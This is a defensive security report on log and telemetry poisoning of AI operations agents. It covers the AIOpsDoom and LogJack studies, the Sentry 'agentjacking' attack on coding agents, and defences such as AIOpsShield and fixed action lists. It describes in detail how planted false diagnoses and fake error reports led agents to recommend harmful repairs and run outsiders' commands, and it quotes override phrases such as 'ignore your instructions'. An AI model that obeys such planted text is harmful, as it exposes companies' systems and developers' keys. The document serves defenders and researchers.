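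These barriers also make ordinary work harder. ICS-CERT notes that some plants have to reprogram their safety controllers fairly often and others need live data from them, so complete isolation isn't always possible. This problem is greater for a company with a repair agent, because it may want the agent to make changes every day. The company could keep the strictest barriers for its backups, passwords and monitoring rules, which an agent rarely needs to change, and allow easier access to the servers the agent repairs.

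## The AIOpsDoom study of agents misled by planted log entries

An attacker may be able to mislead a repair agent using only the company's public website, whereas the intruders at Petro Rabigh had to get past two badly configured firewalls to reach the safety controllers. Pasquini and colleagues built a tool called AIOpsDoom (AIOps is short for "AI for IT operations") to test such attacks and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. In 180 trials on test applications, agents adopted the attacker's harmful repair 90 per cent of the time.

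### From a failed request to a harmful repair

The attacker in the study is an outsider with no password, who can only send requests and look at the responses, as any visitor can. The attacker doesn't know which model or agent the company uses, what its telemetry contains, or whether a human approves repairs.

The attacker first finds out what is visible from outside, such as the type of server software, and then chooses a repair that would weaken the company's security. To justify the repair, the attacker writes a short text blaming the current trouble on a believable cause and recommending the repair.

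Failed requests carry this text into the telemetry. Good software records failed requests in detail, including what the visitor sent, because engineers need to know what went wrong. AIOpsDoom finds the places where a site accepts input and sends each one requests that are likely to fail, with the attacker's text in the parts a visitor controls. This works without advance knowledge of which requests the site will record. On the test shop, 100 requests produced only five or six planted entries on average, but the attack still worked in 92 per cent of trials.

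The same requests also trigger the alert. In the main tests, an alert fired when an application returned more than 100 errors within 60 seconds, which a burst of failing requests can easily cause. The alert starts the agent, which searches recent telemetry for an explanation and finds the one the attacker wrote. If the agent accepts this explanation, it recommends or carries out the harmful repair, and the attacker can then exploit the new weakness.

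Some security measures make planting text easier. Manivannan and Alharthi point out that companies set up decoys, such as fake storage areas, for intruders to touch. If a decoy accepts new files, an attacker can write anything there and expect a defender to read it.

### 180 trials with nothing wrong

Pasquini and colleagues attacked a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. All three were otherwise working normally, so the attack was the only cause of trouble. They tested two agents, ReAct and Flash, which could both read telemetry and run commands. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, while Flash also supervises its own workflow and takes past failures into account. Each agent ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

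The attacker wanted the agent to make one of three repairs: adding an untrusted source of software, returning to an old version with known security holes, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the resulting 36 combinations five times. Another model judged whether the agent's answer matched the attacker's repair. The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no errors.

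| What varied | How often the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, shop 92%, hotel service 82% |
| Agent | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Old version 93%, untrusted source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The most resistant pairing, Flash with GPT-4.1, adopted the attacker's repair in 37 of 45 trials (82 per cent). A later article, Koetzle and Pasquini's *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, gives the overall average as 89.2 per cent instead of 90, a negligible difference.

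By luck, the hotel service was harder to attack. Visitors' text reached its telemetry only in traces that recorded the address of each request. Web addresses can't contain spaces or most punctuation, so software replaces these with codes, which garbled the planted text.

A trial counted as a success if the agent recommended the harmful repair, whether or not it carried the repair out. The 90 per cent figure therefore shows how often the attack misled an agent. An engineer in review mode could still have refused the repair, though Anthropic's test of human approval suggests that many would have approved it. None of the trials combined the attack with a real fault, which would have given the agent a true explanation to find as well.

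The attack also worked with a different kind of alert and with no alert. In a smaller test against Flash with GPT-4.1, Pasquini and colleagues triggered an alert for failed logins, and the attack succeeded in all ten trials. In another, the agent looked for problems on a schedule rather than in response to an alert, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

### Why a false diagnosis works better than a command

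Pasquini and colleagues also tried ordinary prompt injection, using the same delivery method but replacing the false diagnosis with ten standard attack phrases, such as orders to ignore all earlier instructions. None of them worked. In just over half of the runs the agent recognised an attack and suggested countermeasures, and in most of the others it ignored the text. The researchers tried these phrases in only one configuration, the one where their own attack worked best.

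Developers train models to resist explicit commands to abandon their task. A false diagnosis can mislead an agent without diverting it from its task, because the agent is already looking for a cause and a repair, and the planted text supplies both. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking". In reward hacking, a model satisfies its goal through a shortcut its developers did not intend, and here the attacker provides that shortcut.

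Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found a similar pattern with the older model GPT-4o mini. They asked it to label log entries from attacks as harmless, suspicious or malicious. Commands to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious entry labelled harmless, but a false note claiming to come from a security administrator did so for 68 per cent of them. Like a false diagnosis, the note resembles information relevant to the task.

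The way agents investigate also helps the attacker. In SREGym's noisy tests, agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites Riddell and colleagues' analysis of 48,000 simulated diagnoses, in which agents that had adopted an early hint rarely abandoned it, even when later results contradicted it.

Agents can also invent a cause without an attacker's help. In *Causely* (2026), a benchmark study of a commercial diagnostic product, OpenAI's Codex was asked to find the root cause of an incident that had never happened. It connected old errors in the checkout logs to a program restart 74 minutes earlier. It avoided this mistake when the product could report that there was no active root cause. Any repair agent should be allowed to answer that nothing is broken, and in all 180 trials that answer would have been close to the truth.

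Three programs that screen text for prompt injection did little against false diagnoses when Pasquini and colleagues tested them. Microsoft's and Meta's detected none of the planted texts, and a research system called DataSentinel detected 15 per cent. Developers had trained the first two mainly on ordinary prose, so text inside log entries was unlike most of their training data. Such programs also look for text that tells a model to disobey its instructions, and a false diagnosis contains no such text.

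### True details in a false diagnosis

Agents often added details that made the attacker's false explanation more convincing. In one trial, the planted text blamed the web server software without giving a version. The agent looked up the exact version and included it in its diagnosis. The version number was correct and came from inside the system, but it had nothing to do with the errors.

This makes the diagnosis more convincing to a reviewer, who can check the version number, find it correct and trust the rest. But the check only confirms that the agent looked at the server. It doesn't support the stranger's claim that this version caused the errors.

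A reviewer therefore has to trace the cause separately from the details around it. The links that Amazon's Kiro triage agent attaches to each claim would help, but only if they lead to the log entry behind the diagnosis and show which words in it a visitor wrote. Pandey and Bhujang recommend recording which field each piece of text came from and making the model cite the fields that support a verdict of "harmless". A reviewer would probably reject a repair if they saw that its only support was the name of a user who doesn't exist.

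### Tests on newer models

The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the study date from August 2024 and April 2025, and the newer one resisted the attack more often. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested eight models in April 2026. Each acted as an agent that could read cloud logs and run commands, which the test software intercepted before they did any harm. Shah planted 32 different texts and ran each five times per model. Six of the models performed as follows:

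| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran a different dangerous command in about one in five attack trials. It ran no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text apparently influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 18 per cent of trials with harmless logs, so part of its 15.6 per cent rate in attack trials may have been unrelated to the attack.

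Disguise also mattered in this study. GPT-4o refused one obvious attack all five times, but it ran a command that resembled a step from the company's own repair instructions every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a planted command as suspicious but still ran it after removing the worst part.

When told to investigate and report but not make repairs, every model except Llama ran fewer than 2 per cent of the planted commands exactly as written. Llama still ran 30 per cent. The instruction is easy to add, but a company that wants automatic repairs can't use it.

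A low success rate can still be enough for an attacker who keeps trying. At 8.8 per cent per attempt, 20 independent attempts would have an 84 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a text that fails against a model once will probably fail again, but the attacker can change the text.

Later tests show no clear trend. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) reported that attacks on three production models that analysed security logs succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average. Attacks that split the planted text across several log entries, to get past filters that check one entry at a time, succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time. A month later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, researchers misled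 Anthropic's Claude Code with a related attack in nine of ten attempts, and fake error reports sent through the error-tracking service Sentry have also misled coding agents.

These tests used different attacks, tasks and permissions, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Published tests don't yet seem to cover the models of late 2026, such as the two that scored 100 per cent on SREGym-Lite. Those models may well resist the attacks better. Pasquini and colleagues have released AIOpsDoom, so engineers can run it against their own agent on a test copy of their service.

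### How AIOpsShield removes outsiders' text

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes visitors' text from the telemetry before the agent reads it. Because it doesn't try to recognise attacks, it avoids a weakness of filters that look for suspicious phrases, which can miss some attacks. When Pandey and Bhujang added such a filter to their prompt, fake administrator notes still got 22 per cent of malicious entries labelled harmless.

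The preparation happens before the agent goes into service, while no outsider is using the application. The defence uses the attack tool's own software to list every place where the application accepts input, and engineers can add any they know it has missed. It then sends failing requests again, with a harmless marker, a unique string of characters, in place of the attacker's text. Afterwards it searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, because an outsider's text could appear anywhere the marker does.

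Next, the defence makes a template for each kind of entry that contained the marker. For a log line, a language model writes a pattern that separates the fixed words from the parts that vary, such as the time, the error code and the user name. The model is given five versions of the line, with different random characters in place of the marker, so that the pattern also fits unusual text. A program checks that the pattern matches all five and isolates the right part. If the check fails, the model tries again. Traces and metrics usually have a strict format, so an ordinary program can find their structure. The template labels the parts that held the marker as untrusted.

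Once the agent is running, all telemetry it requests passes through AIOpsShield. If an entry fits a template, the defence replaces each untrusted part with a neutral label, such as "User#12", and leaves the rest unchanged. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one unknown user caused 40 failures. Engineers can still read the original telemetry in storage.

The preparation produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel service. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks with the defence in place, and none succeeded.

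They acknowledge several limits:

- The preparation may miss a place where visitors' text enters the telemetry. They consider this unlikely if engineers are thorough, because the company can read its own source code and the attacker usually can't.
- Some entries may have no regular structure for a template to match.
- A pattern written by a language model may be wrong for some inputs, so they advise engineers to check the patterns by hand.
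- An attacker might reach the agent another way, for example through a malicious tool or a compromised software supplier.

The successful test repeated the original attacks and did not include an attacker who knew about AIOpsShield and looked for gaps in it. It therefore shows that the method works where the templates apply, but not how hard it is to find cases they don't cover.

### What the agent loses

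To measure how AIOpsShield affected usefulness, the researchers gave Flash with GPT-4.1 twelve tasks involving real faults and ran each three times. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That result is encouraging but narrow. On five of the twelve tasks, the agent failed every run with or without the defence, so those 15 pairs of runs could not have shown any loss in performance. All twelve tasks also came from just two faults, a wrong network port and a missing database user, which an agent can diagnose without reading anything a customer has typed.

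Other faults depend on exactly what customers type. Suppose a new release of a shop's software crashes whenever a delivery address contains an accented letter. The agent would see that orders to Address#7, Address#31 and Address#58 had failed, but not what the addresses had in common. An engineer with the original log might notice the accented letters within a minute.

The label could include a few more details, chosen from a fixed list. A label such as "Address#7, 42 characters, contains accented letters" would be enough to find this fault, and it would give an attacker almost no room for a message. Otherwise, the agent can report that the cause seems to lie in the hidden text and pass the incident to a person.

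### Checking a gauge and checking a log

Plants also check readings before they use them. A controller can reject a level reading that is above the top of the tank, or one that rises faster than the inlet pipe could fill the tank. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends dealing with manipulated telemetry by comparing different kinds of signal and taking independent measurements, much as an operator compares a level gauge with a flow meter.

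These methods test whether a reading is believable. AIOpsShield instead removes any text an outsider could have written, however believable. This test is better for free text, because attackers write their false diagnoses to be believable. But it also removes honest customers' text, whereas a plant keeps every reading that passes its checks.

The plant's method still suits narrow fields, such as a three-digit error code or a quantity between 1 and 99, because the values are too short to contain a false diagnosis. A company could let the agent see visitors' values that pass a strict check of format or range, and replace everything else with labels.

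Comparing signals works less well against this attack than against a stuck gauge, because one request can produce matching logs, traces and metrics. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) advises companies to treat two sources as independent only after checking who controls each and whether they can fail in the same way.

Protecting the records against tampering doesn't help either. Nobody altered a log in these trials, although the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the study's method an "input integrity attack" (Schneier, in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*). The software accurately recorded what a visitor had sent. A digital seal on the log would confirm only that the record was genuine, so the visitor's false explanation could still mislead the agent.

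Like a plant's proof test, the preparation for AIOpsShield covers only the paths someone tested and goes out of date when the system changes. A new release may add a log message that no template covers, so the company should repeat the preparation before each release.

### When one person controls the alarm and its explanation

An alarm is evidence of a fault because it is more likely to sound when something is broken. A log entry that explains the alarm normally strengthens that evidence, since the two would rarely match by accident. Suppose an online shop gets 1,000 alerts about errors, and a faulty database causes 200 of them. A message blaming the database appears in 60 per cent of those 200 incidents and, by coincidence, in 1 per cent of the other 800. When an agent finds the message, the chance that the database is at fault is:

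no attacker: 120 ÷ (120 + 8) = 94 per cent

Now suppose an attacker causes 50 of the other 800 alerts and plants the message every time:

with an attacker: 120 ÷ (120 + 7.5 + 50) = 68 per cent

The attacker causes only one alert in 20, but the chance that the message is wrong rises from 6 to 32 per cent, because the attacker can set off an alert at any time and plant a message that appears to explain it. Someone who could only plant messages would have to wait for a suitable alert, and someone who could only set off alerts would leave the agent to find its own explanation.

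Redundant sensors can't detect this attack, because the alert is accurate. The application did return more than 100 errors in a minute, and three separate counters would all have reported them. Stuxnet had to show operators false readings, whereas here the readings are all true and only the conclusion that something is broken is false.

An attacker would find it harder to set off an alert that counts the people affected than one that counts errors. If the alert fired only when requests from 50 different signed-in customers failed, a stranger at one computer could not trigger it. An attacker with many stolen accounts still could, and the shop would need another alert for customers who can't sign in.

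An agent should be more suspicious of a log entry when repair advice appears in the part a visitor supplied. Developers sometimes write advice into error messages, but they put it in the fixed text, and an ordinary customer has almost no reason to type a repair instruction into a user name. If one of the 200 real database faults and all 50 attacks produced an entry with such advice, 98 per cent of those entries would come from the attacker. AIOpsShield's templates already separate the fixed text from the visitor's, so the same software could warn engineers about the advice as well as hide it.

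Hiding the text also leaves the attacker in control of the alert. The attacker can no longer dictate the exact repair, but can still choose when to trigger the agent and which page produces the errors. If every error comes from the login page, the agent may restart the login service unnecessarily, without having read any planted text.

The agent therefore needs evidence that a visitor can't produce, which the shop's test orders from outside networks would provide. The applications in the study were working normally, so test orders would probably have gone through during the attack, which is a good reason to delay any repair and call an engineer. The company could enforce this by letting the agent make changes for this kind of alert only while test orders are failing. Because the earlier rule removes the agent's permissions when test orders fail, the company would have to give the agent a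 short time to attempt a repair before that rule takes effect.

An attacker who sends enough traffic to overload the shop can make the test orders fail too. The failed orders would show that customers can't buy anything, but not whether the log's explanation was true. The company would then depend on limits on the agent's actions, such as a fixed list of permitted repairs that includes adding servers but not installing software from a source named in a log.

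## Fake error reports sent to coding agents through Sentry in 2026

In the AIOpsDoom trials, the attacker had to provoke errors and rely on the application to record the planted text. Companies that use the error-tracking service Sentry let anyone send a report directly. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes how one fake report led coding agents to run an outsider's program on developers' computers. Tenet's researchers named the attack "agentjacking".

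### A key that any visitor can copy

When a web page crashes in a customer's browser, the company's servers may never detect it, so the page reports the crash directly to Sentry. It sends the report to an address called a Data Source Name (DSN), which contains a key for the company's project. Any visitor can find the key in the page's code, and the company can't keep it secret because every visitor's browser needs it to send reports.

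Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* says that DSN keys are safe to publish because they only allow people to submit new reports, not read existing ones. Sentry concedes that anyone can use a key to send false information, but calls such abuse rare and offers ways to block senders or replace the key. Its help page *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability* also says that a publicly visible key is not a vulnerability.

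That answer was reasonable when only engineers read the reports. A stranger could fill the list with fake crashes and waste an engineer's time, as a nuisance alarm does. But the reports couldn't run anything, and an engineer would probably have found it odd if a crash report recommended installing an unknown program.

### From a crash report to a command

Coding agents read Sentry's reports through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Sentry supplies an MCP server, a program that fetches reports and passes them to the agent as text. Tenet's researchers put headings and code formatting into the fields of a fake report, including a section titled "Resolution". When the server returned the report, this section looked identical to Sentry's own template, according to The Hacker News.

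The attack took effect when a developer asked an agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry. The agent fetched the fake report and ran the command in its "Resolution" section. The command downloaded a package from npm, a public software library that anyone can contribute to, and ran it with the developer's permissions. Tenet's package only checked what it could reach, such as cloud keys, passwords for code storage and the addresses of private projects. A criminal's package could have stolen all of these.

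An agent that starts work whenever an alert arrives would make the attack easier, because the attacker wouldn't have to wait for a developer's request.

The agent ran the command in its own command line, which it needs for ordinary work such as testing code, following instructions in the text from Sentry. Sentry's server never ran the command. Sentry's *Security*, a set of notes on the server from before the disclosure, lists among its protections against prompt injection that the server's tools don't execute commands supplied by users, and that remained true throughout the attack.

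The same notes include permission to read and change issues. A misled agent might therefore mark a real fault as resolved, which would hide it from engineers much as shelving hides an alarm.

Tenet also tried instructing agents to ignore untrusted data, and they still ran the command. Barak Sternberg, one of the researchers, suggests in TechSpective (2026) that the agent treats the repair as the result of its own investigation, so a warning about outside data never seems to apply. His explanation fits the AIOpsDoom results, where false diagnoses worked and blunt commands failed, but it is still a guess about what happens inside the model. In *Agentjacking*, Callahan (2026) quotes Tenet's conclusion: "You cannot fix this with a better prompt." None of the accounts compares success rates with and without the warning, so the warning may have helped a little.

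### What the three figures count

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with a public key that would accept a fake report. *Agentjacking* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that 71 of them run websites among the million most popular. The count does not show how many of these organisations had connected an agent to Sentry or had let it run commands. Multiplying 2,388 by the 85 per cent success rate, which gives about 2,030, would therefore not estimate how many organisations an attacker could break into.

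The attack worked on many real agents, but accounts differ on what the second figure, "more than 100", refers to. The Hacker News reports that Tenet tested the attack against over 100 organisations. Tenet's own summary gives the figure as the number of agents that acted on a fake report. Hackread's *Agentjacking* gives it as the number of organisations where the attack succeeded, including one technology company worth about $250 billion. An 85 per cent success rate means 85 successes if 100 is the number of tests, or about 118 attempts if it is the number of successes.

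It is unclear which agents the 85 per cent describes, because Vaughan applies it to Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex together, while Callahan applies it to Claude Code alone. The figure therefore can't show whether one product resists the attack better than another. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that nobody knows whether criminals have used the method.

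Pinggy's *Agentjacking* (2026), a software company's blog post, attributes most of the 15 per cent of attacks that failed to agents asking for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. Neither Tenet's summary nor any of the other accounts gives this explanation, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. Even if it is true, asking for confirmation only passes the decision to a developer. If every failure was a request of this kind, and developers approved dangerous commands as often as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the attack would succeed about 98 per cent of the time.

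### Sentry's answer and the researchers' reply

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Pinggy explains that genuine error messages often contain code and notes on repairs, so Sentry can't reliably separate them from malicious ones when they arrive. Sentry thought the defence belonged in software close to the model.

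Sternberg accepts much of this but doesn't think it excuses anyone. Anthropic can't know enough about each customer's business to judge whether a new package is legitimate, and Sentry can't see what an agent does with a report. He compares the situation to early cloud computing, when providers and customers took years to agree on who had to secure what.

Sentry's argument is convincing for the point where reports come in, but Sentry also runs the MCP server that sends them to agents. That server can distinguish the words that arrived in a report from those in Sentry's template. It could strip headings and code formatting from the sender's words and label them as unverified, or replace the words with neutral labels, as AIOpsShield does. Labelling alone wouldn't stop every false diagnosis, but it would make it much harder for a stranger's text to pass as Sentry's advice.

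### Changes since June

Sentry added a filter that blocks one string used in Tenet's tests. An attacker can get around it by using different words. Sentry's documentation still describes public keys as safe and their abuse as rare.

Tenet released agent-jackstop, a free set of protective settings for Claude Code and Cursor. Callahan (2026) explains in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that the main measure blocks all network connections except those on an approved list. The settings also require approval for each command and stop programs from reading the folders where developers usually keep keys. Callahan mentions no changes by Anthropic, OpenAI or Cursor's developer in response to the attack, but they may have made some.

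Some existing settings help. According to Vaughan, Codex by default runs commands in a sandbox that blocks network access and lets the agent change files only in its working folder. Without network access, a command cannot download the attacker's package or send keys out. CPO Magazine reports that sandboxing did not stop the attack, but does not say which settings Tenet tested. A sandbox with an open network would offer little protection against theft. Tenet evidently considers network limits useful, since its own settings depend on them.

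Vaughan's example configuration allows connections to npm and GitHub, a site where developers store code. The attack downloads its package from npm, and anyone can open a GitHub account to receive stolen keys, so both steps could still work. Vaughan also offers a script that searches for suspicious commands before each call to Sentry, but it can examine only the agent's query at that point because the fake report arrives in the reply.

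Like the switch at Buncefield, such a script could be in place for years without anyone noticing that it doesn't work. A company can run its own proof test by sending itself a harmless fake report and checking whether the agent runs the command in it.

Vaughan and Pinggy both recommend replacing exposed keys. That helps if a key has leaked from a program that runs only on the company's servers, but on a public website, visitors can see the new key too.

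The problem extends beyond Sentry. TechSpective names Cloudflare and Datadog as other services with public keys for submitting reports. In August Tenet presented a related attack through Cloudflare, which protects websites from hostile traffic, and Callahan puts the share of Fortune 1000 companies exposed at about 27 per cent. Coker (2026), in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, reports Tenet's estimate that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. Like the figure of 2,388, these are estimates of exposure, not counts of successful attacks.

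### Safe parts and an unsafe combination

Each part of the chain stayed within its permissions:

| Part | What it can do | Why it seemed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry's public key | Submit error reports | It can't read or delete anything |
| Sentry's MCP server | Pass reports to an agent | Its tools don't run users' commands |
| Coding agent | Run commands on a developer's computer | It works on the developer's request |
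| npm | Supply packages that anyone can publish | Nobody has to install them |
| Developer's account | Use the company's keys | The developer needs them |

Together, these permissions let a stranger use the company's keys. Tenet argues that security products miss the attack because they look for unauthorised actions, and every action here is authorised. That is a fair criticism of checks that examine one action at a time, but the claim in the post's title that "Nothing Catches It" is too strong. Blocking the network connection would interrupt the theft even if nobody had recognised an attack.

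Plants try to find such combinations through management of change, a procedure for reviewing a modification before anyone makes it. The review covers how the modification affects the whole process, including equipment that stays the same. At Milford Haven, the flare drum's new system could recycle liquid but emptied the drum too slowly for a major upset. An engineer who checked only whether it could recycle liquid would have approved it.

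Connecting Sentry to a coding agent is a similar change. It changed what a stranger could do with the public key. The key and the agent's command line may both have been in use for years, and a separate review of either would have found nothing new.

One common method for these reviews is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant section by section and uses a fixed list of guide words to ask how the flow in each pipe could depart from its design. The same words work for a feed of error reports:

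| Guide word | Pipe that fills a tank | Error reports that reach an agent |
|---|---|---|
| No | The tank runs empty | Reports stop, and the agent finds no faults |
| More | The tank overflows | Thousands of false reports bury a real one |
| Other than | The wrong liquid arrives | The text comes from a stranger |
| Reverse | Liquid flows back out of the tank | Keys leave the developer's computer |

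The last two rows together describe Tenet's attack. This is easy to see in hindsight, but a team in 2025 might have dismissed both as far-fetched. HAZOP teams also usually set aside scenarios that need two unrelated failures at once, because such accidents are rare. That reasoning doesn't apply to Tenet's attack, because the attacker looks for a path through parts that are all working.

Software teams can't study every combination of tools. An agent with 12 tools has 66 possible pairs. Most pairs are harmless, so a team can start by listing the tools that return text an outsider could have written and the tools that can change something or send data out. If there are four of the first kind and three of the second, the team has 12 paths to examine. Sternberg similarly advises finding out where agents run, what data they use and how much of it comes from outside, then starting with the tools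 that read public data.

The team can look for the easiest place to break each path. A developer who wants help with errors reported in Sentry could run the agent on a separate machine that holds a copy of the code but no keys to live systems. A planted command then couldn't steal those keys from the machine, but it could still damage the copy or slip a harmful change into it, so someone would have to review the code before release.

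The plant procedure depends on people noticing that they are making a change. Replacing a pipe takes a permit, tools and several people, but one developer can connect a new service to an agent in a few minutes. A company would therefore need its agent software to block new connections until someone has reviewed them.

Suppliers can also change a tool after the review. Vaughan recommends fixing the version of each MCP server and checking its data sources as well as its program. The data sources need repeated checks, because fixing the version doesn't control who can write to them. If a company opens a staff-only fault form to its customers, an agent that reads the form starts to receive text from outside the company, even though the agent and its tools haven't changed.

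## Proposals to restrict agents to a fixed list of actions

Tenet's attack worked because the coding agents could run any command. One remedy is to take the command line away from the model and let it choose only from a short list of actions that engineers have prepared. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, describe such a system for responding to security alerts. (SIEM and XDR are types of software that collect security events from a company's machines and respond to them.)

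### Six intents and a separate program

In this design, a small program on each machine sends events to a central manager. The manager groups related events into an incident and passes it to a language model with an excerpt from the log. The model returns an analysis and one or more "intents". An intent specifies an action and its target, but not how to carry it out. The six possible actions are blocking a network address, stopping a running program, quarantining a file, deleting a file, disabling a user account, and running one of the manager's prepared scripts.

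Suppose 300 failed logins arrive from one address, and the model returns the intent "block address" with the argument 203.0.113.40. The manager then makes three checks:

1. The intent is on the list.
2. The argument has the form of a network address.
3. The finished command, which the manager builds by putting the address into a template, uses an approved program and contains no characters that could start a second command.

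The manager sends the command to the small program on the machine, which runs it, only after these checks pass. If planted text caused the model to add a second command after the address, the argument would fail the second check. Tenet's attack would fail the first check, because downloading and running a stranger's package isn't a listed intent.

The sixth intent needs the most care, because the list restricts the agent only as much as the scripts behind it do. A script that accepted free text could restore the model's access to a command line. A cautious company might also drop "delete a file", since quarantine stops a hostile file and engineers can reverse a quarantine.

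The design includes a filter between the manager and the model. The filter uses a language model to check incoming text for planted instructions and outgoing text for private data.

### Tests with 200 hostile inputs and 54 alerts

Koutidis and colleagues tested the filter on 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 ordinary log lines. It raised the share of hostile inputs the model recognised from 25 to 94.5 per cent and wrongly blocked one ordinary line. The median time per message rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because a message that passes needs three model calls in a row. This delay is acceptable when a person will approve the action anyway, but too long for checking each login as it happens.

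The hostile inputs were prompts meant to make models break their rules, taken from three public collections and reworked to look like log entries. They included no false diagnoses like those in the AIOpsDoom trials, so the 94.5 per cent result is weak evidence about the attack that has worked best on repair agents. The test also left out attacks spread over several log lines.

An intruder might even use the filter to hide an attack, since the model never receives the messages it blocks. Someone guessing passwords could put "ignore your instructions" in the user name so that the filter blocks the messages reporting the attempts. A blocked message should therefore go to an engineer as an alarm.

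In a second test, the researchers simulated three attacks on a working system, which produced 54 alerts and 41 proposed actions:

| Simulated attack | Proposed actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 36 blocks of the attacker's address | Right action, right target |
| Running a program that gives an outsider control | 1 order to stop a program | Right action, wrong target |
| Using a stolen account | 4 blocks of the attacker's address | Wrong action, as the account stayed active |

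The system was set to require human approval, and it carried out none of the 41.

Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the design limited the harm from both kinds of mistake, but this is only partly convincing. In the second attack, the model took its target from the wrong field of the alert. The manager would have rejected that target because it didn't have the form of a process number, which identifies a running program. If the field had held a suitable number, the order would have passed. In the third attack, the proposed blocks were on the list and correctly formed, so no check would have stopped them. They would have done little damage, but the intruder could have kept using the stolen account from another address.

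### Conditions that must hold before a pump can start

Plant operators have long worked with a fixed list of actions. Their screens have buttons to open a particular valve or start a particular pump, but no box for typing commands. Starting a pump can still be harmful at the wrong time, so engineers add permissives, which are conditions that must hold before an actuator can move, whatever the operator asks.

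For example, running dry can damage a pump, so its permissives might be that its supply tank holds at least a metre of liquid and that its inlet valve is open. If the operator presses "start" while the valve is shut, the controller ignores the command. A permissive applies before the action, whereas a trip stops equipment already running.

A permissive can allow an unsafe action if the reading it relies on is wrong. If the refinery at Milford Haven had allowed more feed into the debutaniser only while its outlet valve was open, the indicator that wrongly showed the valve as open would have satisfied that condition. A permissive based on the measured flow beyond the valve would have held back the extra feed.

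The online shop could attach permissives to each action on its agent's list. A server restart might require that the remaining servers can carry the current traffic and that no release or other restart is in progress. The program that carries out the restart should check these conditions itself, using data from the load balancer, not the agent.

The check also has to happen just before the command runs. In the test by Koutidis and colleagues, 19 to 58 seconds passed between an alert and a proposed action, and human approval could add several minutes. In that time a program may end and the operating system may reuse its process number for another program. An approved order to stop process 4312 could then stop the shop's database. Comparing the program's name and start time right before running the command would prevent this.

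### A permitted action with the wrong target

A button that closes a valve always closes the same valve, but a "block address" command can be aimed at any of about 4.3 billion targets, even if it accepts only IPv4 addresses. An attacker who can't invent a command may still be able to choose the target of a permitted one.

Suppose the shop's servers sit behind a load balancer. Every request then reaches them from the balancer's address, so the software reads the customer's address from an extra field in the request. If nobody has configured that field carefully, a visitor can put any address in it. An attacker sends 300 failed logins and enters the address that the payment company uses to send payment confirmations. The agent blocks that address, and the shop stops receiving the confirmations.

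All three of the manager's checks pass. The filter finds nothing because the attacker planted a number rather than instructions, and the model reasoned correctly from the false record.

An accurate IP address can also be the wrong target, because a mobile phone network may put thousands of customers behind one address. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that grouping events too coarsely can combine the activity of unrelated people who share an address. An attacker on the phone network could get everyone who shares their address blocked without forging anything.

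Other actions can go wrong in similar ways. The table includes isolating a server, which a list for the shop might well permit:

| Permitted action | How an attacker could misdirect it | Condition that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Forge the payment company's address | The firewall's own record shows the attack coming from that address |
| Disable an account | Enter wrong passwords for the on-call engineer | Someone has logged in to the account from an unusual place |
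| Isolate a server | Plant signs of a break-in in a healthy server's log | Network equipment has recorded unusual traffic from that server, and enough others remain |
| Quarantine a file | Name a file the shop needs in a fake report | The file isn't part of the current release |

The second row is particularly dangerous because it could lock out the person who would correct the agent.

Checking an argument's form prevents some disasters. For example, the range 0.0.0.0/0 covers every IPv4 address, so blocking it would cut off nearly all customers. A pattern that accepts only single addresses would reject that range. But it would accept either the payment company's address or an intruder's, so the manager also needs to know where the argument came from.

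Manivannan and Alharthi separate the fields a cloud provider fills in from those the visitor supplies, and their prototype links events using only the provider's fields. The shop's manager could apply this idea to actions by having the model return only the incident's number, then looking up the address in the firewall's record. A misled model could still choose the wrong incident, but it couldn't introduce an address that had never contacted the shop.

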